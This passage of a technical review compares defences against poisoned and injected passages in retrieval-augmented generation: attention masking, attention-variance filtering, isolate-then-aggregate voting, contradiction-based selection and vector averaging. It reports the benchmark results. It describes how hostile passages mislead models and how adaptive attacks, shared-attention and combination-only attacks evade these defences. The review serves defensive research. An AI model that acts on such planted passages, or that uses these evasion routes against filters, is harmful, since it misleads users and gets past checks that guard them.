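GuardRAG and GRADA compare the passages before the language model processes them. Two newer defences work inside the model, through its attention mechanism. One stops the passages from affecting each other during processing. The other uses attention to find the passage that seems to have influenced the answer most, and removes it if it stands out.

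### Attention in a joined prompt

A language model turns each token into a vector and updates that vector in a series of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens. In the phrase "the highest mountain", for example, the vector for "mountain" can pick up information from "highest". When the model updates the token at position r, the weight it gives to the token at position c is

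a(r, c) = exp(q_r · k_c / √d) ÷ Σ exp(q_r · k_j / √d), with the sum running over all positions j ≤ r

The model computes the vector q_r from the token it is updating and the vector k_c from the token it is drawing on. Both vectors have d entries. The better the two vectors match, the larger the weight. The weights add up to 1, so giving more to one token leaves less for the rest. Each layer does this calculation in several parallel units, called heads.

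The condition j ≤ r is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. These models are trained to predict the next token, and the mask prevents them from using that token to make the prediction. The mask still applies when the model answers questions.

In a joined prompt, the causal mask makes the order of the passages matter. The model processes the first passage without information from the others, while the vectors for the tenth can include information from all nine before it. The passage about Mount Fuji can affect how the model represents a later passage about Everest if it comes first, but if it comes last, it can't affect the representations of the honest passages, though they can still affect its own.

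### Blocking attention between passages

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, propose removing these connections. Their method, Sparse Document Attention, changes only the mask. The token at position r may draw on the token at position c if c does not come after r and at least one of these conditions holds:

- c belongs to the instruction at the start of the prompt.
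- r belongs to the question or to the answer that the model is writing.
- r and c belong to the same passage.

The diagram shows the rule applied to an instruction, two passages of two tokens each, and a question. Each row is a token the model is updating, and each column is a token it might attend to. A dot marks a connection that both masks allow, and a cross marks one that only the ordinary causal mask allows.

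| | Instruction | Everest | highest | Fuji | highest | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | ● | | | | | |
| **Everest** | ● | ● | | | | |
| **highest** | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| **Fuji** | ● | × | × | ● | | |
| **highest** | ● | × | × | ● | ● | |
| **Question** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The new mask removes four of the 21 connections here, but it removes a much larger share in a real prompt. With k passages of n tokens each, the ordinary mask allows about (kn)²/2 connections among passage tokens, and the new one allows about k × n²/2. The new mask therefore keeps about 1/k of these connections, or a tenth with ten passages.

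The bottom row has no crosses because the question and the answer still draw on every passage. The model can therefore combine facts from several passages, as in Fusion-in-Decoder, but a hostile passage can still get most of the attention when the model writes its answer. The mask doesn't limit how much attention a passage gets, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that certified accuracy requires.

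Other researchers had already used such masks to save computation. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses one to process very large numbers of documents, with no attacker involved. Dekel and colleagues believe they are the first to use one to defend against hostile passages.

### Results with one hostile passage

Dekel and colleagues tested the mask on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The third is TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Every prompt included one PoisonedRAG-style passage written by GPT-4o. The table gives the results for Llama-8B with E5, the strongest of the three retrievers they tried.

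| Dataset | Passages in the prompt | Attack success, ordinary mask | Attack success, new mask | Accuracy, ordinary mask | Accuracy, new mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5 | 41% | 17% | 33% | 37% |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 36% | 10% | 35% | 37% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 68% | 41% | 15% | 23% |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 66% | 28% | 18% | 26% |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 47% | 20% | 54% | 69% |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 41% | 11% | 57% | 74% |

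Diluting the attack by increasing the number of passages from five to ten lowered its success rate on HotpotQA by 13 points with the new mask, but by only two with the ordinary one.

The mask also worked on a larger model, Llama-70B. With five passages, it cut the attack's success rate from 39% to 18% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 40% on HotpotQA. Accuracy rose by only two or three percentage points.

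The mask helped Llama-8B much less when two of the five passages were hostile. It reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 52% to 39%, but accuracy also fell, from 25% to 23%. RAGDefender, a filter that looks for similar passages, did better, with an attack success rate of 19% and an accuracy of 35%. With only one hostile passage, however, the attack succeeded on 33% of questions with RAGDefender, almost twice as many as with the mask.

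### Why accuracy gained less

On Natural Questions with five passages, the attack's success fell by 24 points but accuracy rose by only four. Dekel and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes replaced the attacker's answer with a different wrong one, taken from a benign passage or from memory. The share of responses containing neither the correct answer nor the attacker's fits this explanation, as it was at least 26% with the ordinary mask and at least 46% with the new one.

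There may have been little accuracy to regain, because retrieved passages often don't contain the answer, and removing the attacker's influence can't supply it. Dekel and colleagues don't report the system's accuracy on the same questions with retrieved passages and no attack, so we can't compare the 37% with a clean baseline.

The scoring also contributes to the gap. Dekel and colleagues searched each response for the correct answer and the attacker's answer. They counted a response containing both as correct and also as a successful attack, so removing the attacker's answer from such a response lowers the attack's success rate without changing accuracy. These responses were common with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. With five passages from TriviaQA and the ordinary mask, its accuracy was 80% and the attack's success rate was 81%, so at least 61% of its responses contained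 both answers.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how far this kind of scoring can mislead. They tested 100 HotpotQA questions with one hostile passage each, with and without the defence TrustRAG. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses either way, but a second language model classified 35 responses as endorsing that answer without the defence and 11 with it. Many of TrustRAG's responses named the false answer to question it.

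Dekel and colleagues also had a second model score the responses, though it still counted any response that included the attacker's answer as a successful attack. For Llama-8B with five passages from Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 53% to 28% and accuracy rose from 40% to 48%. The gain in accuracy was twice as large as with text matching, but only about a third of the drop in attack success.

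### Whether hostile passages corrupt honest ones

Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a hostile passage change the model's representation of honest ones. To test this, they ran Llama-8B on prompts from Natural Questions, once with the ordinary attention mask and once with the new one, and saved the vectors for the honest passages. They then hid all but one honest passage, gave the model that passage's saved vectors, and recorded the probability of the first token of the correct answer. This probability averaged 0.049 with vectors from the ordinary mask and 0.060 with vectors from the new one, a statistically significant difference.

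This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Dekel and colleagues made no comparison with prompts that contained only honest passages. Honest passages also affect each other under the ordinary mask, and that alone could account for the difference. In their main experiments, they put the hostile passage last, where the causal mask already keeps it from affecting the honest passages. If they also put it last in this test, it can't have caused the difference.

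Another of their experiments varied the position on Natural Questions. The table shows how the new mask changed the attack's success rate:

| Model | Passages in the prompt | Hostile passage first | Hostile passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 5 | 42% → 28% | 45% → 27% |
| Llama-8B | 10 | 36% → 13% | 40% → 17% |
| Qwen-7B | 5 | 51% → 32% | 54% → 39% |
| Qwen-7B | 10 | 48% → 15% | 47% → 28% |
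| Mistral-7B | 5 | 49% → 33% | 55% → 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 42% → 23% | 48% → 31% |

The mask helped by 15 to 23 points when the hostile passage came last. If it worked mainly by protecting honest passages, it should have given no benefit in that position and the most benefit when the hostile passage came first. Only Qwen-7B with ten passages showed a much larger benefit when the hostile passage was first. Corruption of the honest passages may therefore play some part, but it can't be the main reason for the results when the hostile passage is last.

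Another possible reason is that the mask also cuts the hostile passage off from the honest ones before it. Dekel and colleagues mention that honest passages can influence the hostile one, but they didn't test this separately. The model may also rely less on all of its passages because the new mask differs from the one used in training. That would lower the attack's success without protecting anything, and it would help accuracy most on questions the model can answer from memory. The large gains on TriviaQA would fit this, since language models can answer many trivia questions that way.

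The size of the effect is also uncertain. For Llama-8B with five passages, of which the hostile one came last, the attack's success fell from 45% to 27% in this experiment and from 41% to 17% in the main one. The two setups appear to be the same, and Dekel and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### What the mask costs

Dekel and colleagues measured the drawback on 1,000 HotpotQA questions that each need at least two documents. The prompts contained only the documents with the necessary facts.

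| Model | Ordinary mask | New mask | New mask after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen-7B | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 73% | 80% |

The models lost three to seven points of accuracy, a modest loss for questions that depend on combining documents. This confirms that they can still do much of the combining while they process the question and write the answer.

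Fine-tuning on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions more than made up for the loss. But Dekel and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary ones without this training. Some of the improvement, particularly Llama-8B's 21 points, probably comes from practice on HotpotQA and might have appeared with the ordinary mask too. They also didn't test the fine-tuned models under attack. If the mask works partly by making a model rely less on its passages, training the model to use them well again could weaken the protection.

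Developers can use the mask only if they control the model's attention. This rules out commercial models accessed through a provider's interface, unless the provider adds the mask.

### Using attention to find the hostile passage

The Attention-Variance Filter by Choudhary and colleagues measures how the model distributes attention across the passages, without changing the attention mask. They reason that one passage can override nine others only if it has an unusually large influence on the answer, and that this influence should be visible in the attention weights.

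The filter first has the model answer from all the passages. For each token i of the response and each token j of the prompt, it averages the attention weight over all layers and heads to get A(i, j). The score of passage z is then

Score(z) = Σ A(i, j), summed over all response tokens i and the α most-attended tokens j in the passage

Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and no limit. A limit keeps long passages from scoring highly just because they have more tokens to add up. The filter then converts each score into a share of the total:

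Share(z) = 100 × Score(z) ÷ (sum of the scores of all passages in the prompt)

If ten passages influence the response equally, each has a share of 10 and the variance of the shares is zero. One dominant passage raises the variance. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 26.2, which is the mean plus one standard deviation of the variance measured on clean RealtimeQA prompts with Llama-2-7B.

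Suppose the model has answered "Mount Fuji" from ten passages. The score of the Fuji passage is 0.56 and all ten scores add up to 2.0, so its share is 28%. The nine honest passages have shares of 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6%. The squared differences from the average of 10 add up to 372, and the Fuji passage accounts for 324 of that. The variance is 37.2, which is above the threshold, so the filter removes the passage with the largest share.

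If the filter may remove more than one passage, it runs the model again on the remaining nine and recalculates the shares. If these stayed in proportion, they would range from 8.3 to 13.9, with a variance of about 2.6, and the filter would stop. It also stops once it has removed as many passages as the attacker is assumed to control, which was one out of ten in the main experiments. The model then answers from the remaining passages.

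The threshold of 26.2 is fairly high. If one passage gets s percent of the attention and the other nine split the rest equally, the variance is (s − 10)²/9. This exceeds 26.2 only when s is above about 25, so a hostile passage can get twice its equal share of the attention without triggering the filter.

Attention also depends on position, since tokens near the end of the prompt tend to get slightly more. To reduce this effect, the filter sorts the passages by attention score before calculating the variance. Sorting them requires an extra run of the model.

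### Results for the filter

The table gives results for Mistral-7B and GPT-4o with ten passages from Google Search, one of them adversarial, and no limit on α. Mistral-7B's undefended accuracy on RealtimeQA is far higher here than Xiang and colleagues measured, so the gains are smaller than they would be from their lower baseline.

| Model and dataset | Filter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, injected instruction | Attack success, injected instruction | Accuracy, PoisonedRAG | Attack success, PoisonedRAG |
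|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | No | 72.0% | 52.2% | 26.6% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Yes | 64.0% | 65.0% | 2.4% | 56.8% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | No | 62.0% | 40.8% | 24.6% | 52.0% | 9.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Yes | 58.0% | 50.2% | 5.8% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, RealtimeQA | No | 69.8% | 52.4% | 33.4% | 55.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o, RealtimeQA | Yes | 63.0% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 9.2% |
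| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | No | 61.2% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 56.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | Yes | 55.8% | 52.0% | 11.4% | 58.8% | 1.6% |

The filter lowered the attack's success in every row and raised accuracy under attack, though by as little as 0.8 points. It also lowered accuracy without an attack by 4 to 8 points. The keyword aggregation method of Xiang and colleagues was slightly more accurate than the filter for GPT-4o on RealtimeQA, with and without an attack.

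Whether the filter is worth using depends partly on how often attacks happen. If it loses L points of accuracy on clean prompts and gains G points on attacked ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked prompts exceeds

p = L ÷ (L + G)

For the two models on RealtimeQA, the filter breaks even when p, the share of queries attacked, is between 38% and 54%, depending on the attack. Few systems would face attacks on that scale. Undefended GPT-4o was much more vulnerable on HotpotQA, with passages from Wikipedia. The filter raised its accuracy there from 10.6% to 35.6% under an injected instruction and from 20.4% to 41.2% under PoisonedRAG, and lowered its clean accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the break-even p is about 5% or 6%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a developer may well accept several ordinary mistakes to prevent one answer chosen by an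 attacker.

The choice of α can matter a lot. With Llama-2-7B and Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, an injected instruction still succeeded 45.6% of the time when the score included every token, but only 6.4% when it included just the top five. When every token counts, a longer benign passage can match the total of a short instruction, which has fewer tokens to add up.

### When the filter removes the wrong passage

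The filter targets the passage that dominates the response, which may be a benign passage. Suppose one passage names Everest, the attacker's passage names Fuji, and the other eight are irrelevant. If the model correctly answers "Everest", most of the attention may go to the Everest passage. The filter would then remove that passage and leave the Fuji passage as the only evidence, which could change the model's answer to "Fuji".

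Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer. Real searches often don't meet that condition. Without any attack, the filter removed a passage from about a quarter of RealtimeQA prompts and 36% of Natural Questions prompts, with both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Most of these removals did no harm, because the remaining passages were enough.

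Several hostile passages can also share the attention, so that none stands out. When four of ten passages were hostile, PoisonedRAG succeeded on about 33% of questions in a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, averaged over the models. Attackers who adapt to the filter have done better. Choudhary and colleagues measured success rates of up to 35%, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, later measured 72.3% on Natural Questions.

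### How much attention reveals about influence

Choudhary and colleagues use attention as an approximate sign of influence and don't claim that it measures causation. It can miss influence in at least two ways. In a joined prompt, the vectors for an honest passage may already include information from a hostile passage before it, so the model can pick up the attacker's claim by attending to the honest passage. The question comes after the passages in their prompt, so its vectors can also carry the claim, and the filter doesn't count attention to the question. Combining the filter with Sparse Document Attention would prevent the first problem but not the second.

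A more direct test is to remove a passage and ask the question again. Dahal and Xiong do this with hostile passages, keeping the others in the same order and adding no replacements. If the attacker's answer disappears, the response depended on what they removed. They know which passages are hostile, but a defender who doesn't would need ten more model calls to test ten passages one at a time, and could still miss two hostile passages if either one is enough to produce the attacker's answer.

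*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that attention concentrates on hostile passages. The paper describes D-SCAN, a simple classifier trained to recognise attacked prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's attention. Two of the five passages in each attacked prompt were hostile. On three sets of multi-hop questions, D-SCAN rated a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one 83% to 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93), compared with 50% for guessing. It also detected many attacks that failed to change the answer.

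Passage length may explain part of these results. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that the hostile passages in the D-SCAN test had 119 to 162 words, while the honest ones had exactly 100. Word count alone separated them almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. D-SCAN divides attention by passage length, but this may not remove every effect of length, so D-SCAN's results are weak evidence about attention itself.

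The PoisonedRAG passages in the tests by Choudhary and colleagues had a similar flaw. Each repeated its false claim twice, which made it about twice as long as an honest passage and may have attracted extra attention. The injected instructions are better evidence. On RealtimeQA they were almost exactly as long as the honest passages (about 193 characters), yet with Mistral-7B the filter cut their success rate from 26.6% to 2.4%. Length can't explain that result, so the filter must have detected something else about them.

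The filter needs attention weights, which commercial providers generally don't share. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on the same prompt and used its attention to choose which passage to remove. This worked fairly well, but it assumes that the same passage influences both models. If a passage influences only one of them, Mistral-7B's attention might be a poor guide to which passage to remove.

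## Answering from passages separately and combining the answers

Sparse Document Attention doesn't limit how much one passage can influence the answer. Developers can impose a limit by giving the model the passages in separate calls and then combining the answers. Xiang and colleagues call this strategy isolate-then-aggregate and use it in RobustRAG, a system they first posted in 2024. Its rules for combining answers are simple enough that one can prove some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes.

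### Dividing the passages into groups

RobustRAG divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω neighbouring passages, which makes m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups (the brackets mean rounding up). The model answers the question once for each group, seeing only that group's passages. Each passage belongs to one group, so k′ hostile passages can change at most k′ of the m answers. The table shows the effect of one hostile passage among ten.

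| Passages per group (ω) | Separate answers (m) | Answers the attacker can't change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is concatenating RAG, which has no guarantee because all ten passages form one group and the hostile one can change the only answer. Groups of five give no guarantee either, because the one honest answer and the one hostile answer tie. Smaller groups give more protection but leave the model less text in each call. Xiang and colleagues used groups of one in their main experiments.

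### Voting and counting keywords

For multiple-choice questions, the system can simply take a vote. With ten passages, an injected hostile passage pushes out the tenth-ranked honest one, and the other nine give the same answers as before. If those nine split 6 to 3 in favour of Everest over Fuji, the attacker can only make the result 6 to 4, so Everest is safe. If they split 5 to 4, the attacker can force a tie, and there is no guarantee. In general, the winner is certain if

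v₁ − v₂ > k′

where v₁ and v₂ are the honest votes for the leading answer and the runner-up.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" are different strings. RobustRAG's first solution is keyword aggregation:

1. The model answers from each group or says that it doesn't know. The number of actual answers is n.
2. The system extracts keywords from each answer, such as names, nouns and numbers, along with short phrases made of them. It counts each keyword once per answer, so an answer that repeats "Fuji" fifty times adds only one to the count.
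3. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(α × n, β).
4. It sorts these keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model with the question. This final call contains no passages.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all nine honest passages and the hostile one produce answers, n is 10 and the threshold is min(2, 3) = 2. "Fuji" appears in none of the honest answers, so its count is at most 1 and the system drops it. If the hostile passage produces no answer, the threshold is 1.8, so a keyword must still appear in at least two answers.

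The attacker can still get a keyword into the final prompt if it appears in exactly one honest answer. If one honest answer mentions K2, a hostile passage that also produces "K2" raises the keyword's count to 2, which is enough to include it. To certify a question, the researchers run the final call with every combination of such keywords and require a correct response each time. Three keywords give eight combinations. If there are more than 15, they stop and count the question as uncertified.

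The threshold gives less protection when few passages produce answers. With four honest answers and one hostile one, n is 5 and the threshold is 1, so the hostile answer alone is enough to get "Fuji" into the final prompt. The published certification procedure uses only keywords from the honest answers, so as written it doesn't cover this case. The researchers' code may handle it separately, but if it doesn't, some of the questions they count as certified may not be safe.

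### Adding up probabilities

The second method, decoding aggregation, combines the groups at every token of the answer. For each possible next token t, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to it in the separate calls:

S(t) = Σ p(t | question, group j, answer so far), with the sum running over the groups j

This resembles the variant of the original RAG system that summed over passages at every token, but here the groups have equal weight, so an attacker can't gain influence by getting a high score from the retriever. A probability is at most 1, so each hostile group adds at most 1 to any token's total.

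Let A and B be the two largest totals from the honest groups alone. The leading token is certain to win if

A − B > η + k′

where η is the lead that the system requires before it accepts a token. For short answers η is 0, so with one hostile passage the honest lead must be greater than 1. If "Everest" has a total of 5.8 and "Fuji" has 2.1, the attacker can raise "Fuji" only to 3.1. If the totals are 4.2 and 3.5, the attacker can raise "Fuji" to 4.5 and win. The condition has to hold for every token, so one close decision anywhere in the answer prevents certification.

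This would make long answers almost impossible to certify, so for those η is greater than 0. When the lead is too small, the system uses the token the model would have written without any passages, which the attacker can't affect. With η = 4 and one hostile passage, an honest lead above 5 guarantees the leading token, and a lead of 3 or less guarantees the token written without passages. In between, the attacker can determine which of the two appears. The certified score is the worst score among all the texts that could result from these choices. A few experiments had more than 1,000 possible texts, and the researchers scored a random 100, so those certified scores are estimates.

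### Results on the original models

Xiang and colleagues tested one hostile passage among ten. It contained either an injected instruction or false evidence in the style of PoisonedRAG, repeated ten times to strengthen the attack. The table gives accuracy, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Model and dataset | System | Clean | Injected instruction | False evidence | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
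| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Concatenating RAG | 69% | 5% (66%) | 16% (80%) | none |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Keywords | 71% | 72% (15%) | 72% (15%) | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Decoding | 62% | 57% (5%) | 56% (11%) | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Concatenating RAG | 57% | 2% (93%) | 33% (38%) | none |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Keywords | 56% | 55% (10%) | 55% (9%) | 31% |
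| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Decoding | 53% | 51% (6%) | 51% (5%) | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | Concatenating RAG | 65.4% | 10.2% (82.2%) | 51.6% (31.6%) | none |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | Keywords | 56.4% | 52.6% (5.0%) | 51.6% (4.6%) | 37.8% |

With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, RAG that concatenates passages lost 64 points of accuracy under injection and 53 under false evidence, while keyword aggregation lost none. GPT-3.5 benefited less. Under false evidence, its accuracy was 51.6% with or without keyword aggregation, which prevented most of the attacker's chosen answers but didn't produce more correct ones.

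Keyword aggregation kept 72% accuracy under both attacks on Mistral-7B, but only 38% is certified. For about a third of the questions, the answer survived these attacks but a stronger attack might change it. Some of these answers might also survive stronger attacks, because the certification counts a question as a failure whenever there are too many combinations to check. If the certificates are sound, accuracy against the best possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

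Certified accuracy was much higher on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, at 71% for Mistral-7B, because votes for a few fixed options are easy to count. It stayed above 50% when three of the ten passages were hostile, but no question can be certified when five are. If the attacker modifies a passage instead of injecting one, certified accuracy for short answers on RealtimeQA falls to 28% with the keyword method and 23% with the decoding method.

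Search results limit what anyone can certify. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), only 26% of the passages for the RealtimeQA questions contained the correct answer word for word. At that rate, only two or three of every ten passages would contain it, which makes a majority for the correct answer unlikely.

### Later measurements

All three models date from 2023 or earlier. Choudhary and colleagues later tested keyword aggregation on newer models, again with one hostile passage in ten. Each cell shows accuracy on RealtimeQA, first with RAG that concatenates all passages and then with keyword aggregation.

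| Model | Clean | Injected instruction | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.0% → 56.0% | 52.2% → 54.0% | 50.0% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% → 61.0% | 48.4% → 61.0% | 21.0% → 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 56.0% → 41.0% | 24.3% → 40.0% | 46.3% → 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% → 64.2% | 52.4% → 63.4% | 55.6% → 62.6% |

The defence still helps in most cases, but by much less than in the original tests. It also lowers accuracy by 6 to 16 points when there is no attack. Across five models and three datasets, keyword aggregation was less accurate than RAG that concatenates the passages in 13 of 15 comparisons without an attack. For GPT-4o on RealtimeQA, it improves overall accuracy only if attackers target more than about 34% of questions with injected instructions, or 44% with PoisonedRAG passages.

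Xiang and colleagues claim that the effect on clean accuracy is minimal in most cases, but their own GPT-3.5 results show a loss of nine points on RealtimeQA. For Mistral-7B they found a gain of two points, while Shen and colleagues measured a loss of eight, from 64% to 56%, on the same 100 questions. Different scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Xiang and colleagues accepted any response that contained the right answer, even if it named several candidates, as a model may well do when it writes the final answer from a list of keywords. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the responses, which is probably stricter.

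The multiple-choice comparison may also be unfair to RobustRAG. Choudhary and colleagues report separate results for keywords and decoding on these questions, so they apparently used RobustRAG's free-text methods where a simple vote would have worked better. Mistral-7B's clean accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 81% with voting in the original RobustRAG paper but 58% with keyword aggregation in theirs.

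The two kinds of defence can also work together. In all 18 comparisons by Choudhary and colleagues, running the Attention-Variance Filter before keyword aggregation raised accuracy under attack and lowered the attack success rate.

### Using contradictions and source rank

RobustRAG's final call sees only a list of keywords or a running total of probabilities, so it loses most of what the passages contain. ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep. Shen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RobustRAG, designed it in four steps:

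1. The model answers from each passage alone. The system drops passages for which the model says it doesn't know.
2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. It joins the selected passages into one prompt, and the model answers from them.

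Suppose four passages name Everest, one names Fuji and five are irrelevant. The largest consistent set is the four Everest passages, so the final prompt excludes the Fuji passage. If only one passage names Everest, the two sets are the same size and the method keeps the higher-ranked passage, whereas RobustRAG cannot break such a tie.

The table compares accuracy when an injected instruction appears in the first or last of ten passages. The RealtimeQA results use 100 questions and the Natural Questions results use 500.

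| Model | System | RealtimeQA: clean | First | Last | Natural Questions: clean | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Concatenating RAG | 64% | 49% | 12% | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG (keywords) | 56% | 53% | 55% | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Concatenating RAG | 64% | 48% | 13% | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% |
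| Llama-3.2-3B | RobustRAG (keywords) | 65% | 61% | 60% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 68% | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Concatenating RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 70% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG was the most accurate of the three systems in every column with an attack, and without an attack it was at most one point less accurate than concatenating RAG. For GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, it would be more accurate overall than concatenating RAG if attackers targeted more than 5% to 8% of questions, though its one-point loss on 100 clean questions could easily be chance.

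Position affected concatenating RAG far more here than in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, at least with the two small models. Repeating an instruction ten times at the end of the prompt is evidently very effective against Mistral-7B, which may explain much of the gap between the 5.0% and 52.2% that other researchers measured.

False evidence did less damage to the larger model. With no defence, GPT-4o-mini was 58.6% accurate on Natural Questions when the false passage came first and 63.6% when it came last. Keyword aggregation did slightly worse than no defence, at 58.0% and 58.8%. ReliabilityRAG scored 64.2% and 65.8%.

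### How far to trust the rank and the guarantee

Xiang and colleagues excluded rank as evidence because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting such manipulation, so a hostile page is much more likely to appear low in the results than at the top. This argument is reasonable for a large search engine. But in a company's document store, a dense retriever often gives the top rank to a passage that copies the question, so preferring higher ranks would favour the attacker.

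The experiments don't test the argument directly, because they measure how much harm a hostile passage does at each rank but not how hard it is to reach that rank. Google's snippets were often cut off, so the researchers reordered the results with a reranker and then replaced the passage at a chosen rank with hostile text.

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's certificate. If the contradiction detector made no mistakes, all honest answers agreed, and fewer than half of the passages were hostile, the largest consistent set would be exactly the honest passages. For a detector that makes mistakes, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a hostile passage shrinks exponentially as the number of relevant passages grows. The proof requires that at most a fifth of the passages are hostile and that errors are independent and rare enough. Independence is a strong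 assumption, because an attacker who finds wording that the detector misreads could cause the same error against every honest answer.

The proof applies only when there are enough passages, so the researchers also simulated smaller cases. With ten relevant passages and a detector that wrongly reported 5% of contradictions and missed 20% or 40% of real ones, hostile passages rarely got through until there were about three of them. The guarantee covers which passages the system selects, not whether its answer to a particular question is correct.

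When a search returns many passages, checking every possible set takes too long. A second version of ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two passages each, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones, generates an answer from each sample, and applies the contradiction test to the 20 answers. If a hostile passage has a tenth of the total weight, a sample contains no hostile passage with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 20 samples will then be free of hostile passages about 98% of the time.

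The measured protection was much weaker when the hostile passage ranked first among 50, which gave it almost exactly a tenth of the weight. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the hostile passage then reached the final prompt for 61.4% of questions, probably because most other passages were irrelevant and it made up a much larger share of those that produced an answer. Accuracy was still 55.2%, compared with 38.8% for concatenating RAG. When the hostile passage ranked last, it reached the prompt for only 0.8% of questions.

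Shen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to avoid contradictions by offering both the right and the wrong answer. When the attack passage was ranked first, it reached the final prompt for 72.4% of questions, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually picked the right answer. They acknowledge a more worrying attack that they didn't test, in which a passage could produce a harmless answer when the model sees it alone and mislead the model only when other passages are present. ReliabilityRAG would select that passage and then join it with others in one prompt. RobustRAG with groups of one never puts two passages in the same call, so the attack wouldn't work there.

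### Combining passages before the model answers

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate calls by combining the passages as vectors. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible subsets of three, and represents each subset by joining the vectors of its passages. It then picks the subset with the smallest distance around it that covers more than half of all subsets. It averages the vectors of the three passages in that subset, giving more weight to those that resemble the question, and feeds the average to the language model in place of text. For models that accept only text, Llama-3-8B first converts the average back into words.

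The method relies on most subsets being clean. With one hostile passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets (62.5%) don't contain it. With two, only 20 are clean, less than half. The tests nominally used 20% hostile passages, but the count was rounded down, so only one of the eight passages was hostile.

The table shows results under PoisonedRAG. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the attack success rate, in that order.

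| Model and dataset | Concatenating RAG | RobustRAG (keywords) | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 61 / 26 / 46% | 67 / 66 / 9% | 60 / 62 / 1% |
| Mistral-7B, MS-MARCO | 58 / 33 / 18% | 61 / 66 / 12% | 57 / 63 / 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 55 / 17 / 48% | 57 / 56 / 24% | 49 / 37 / 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 67 / 31 / 45% | 48 / 40 / 8% | 53 / 49 / 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, MS-MARCO | 73 / 35 / 33% | 59 / 40 / 7% | 63 / 68 / 1% |
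| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 55 / 23 / 43% | 44 / 31 / 10% | 50 / 49 / 0% |

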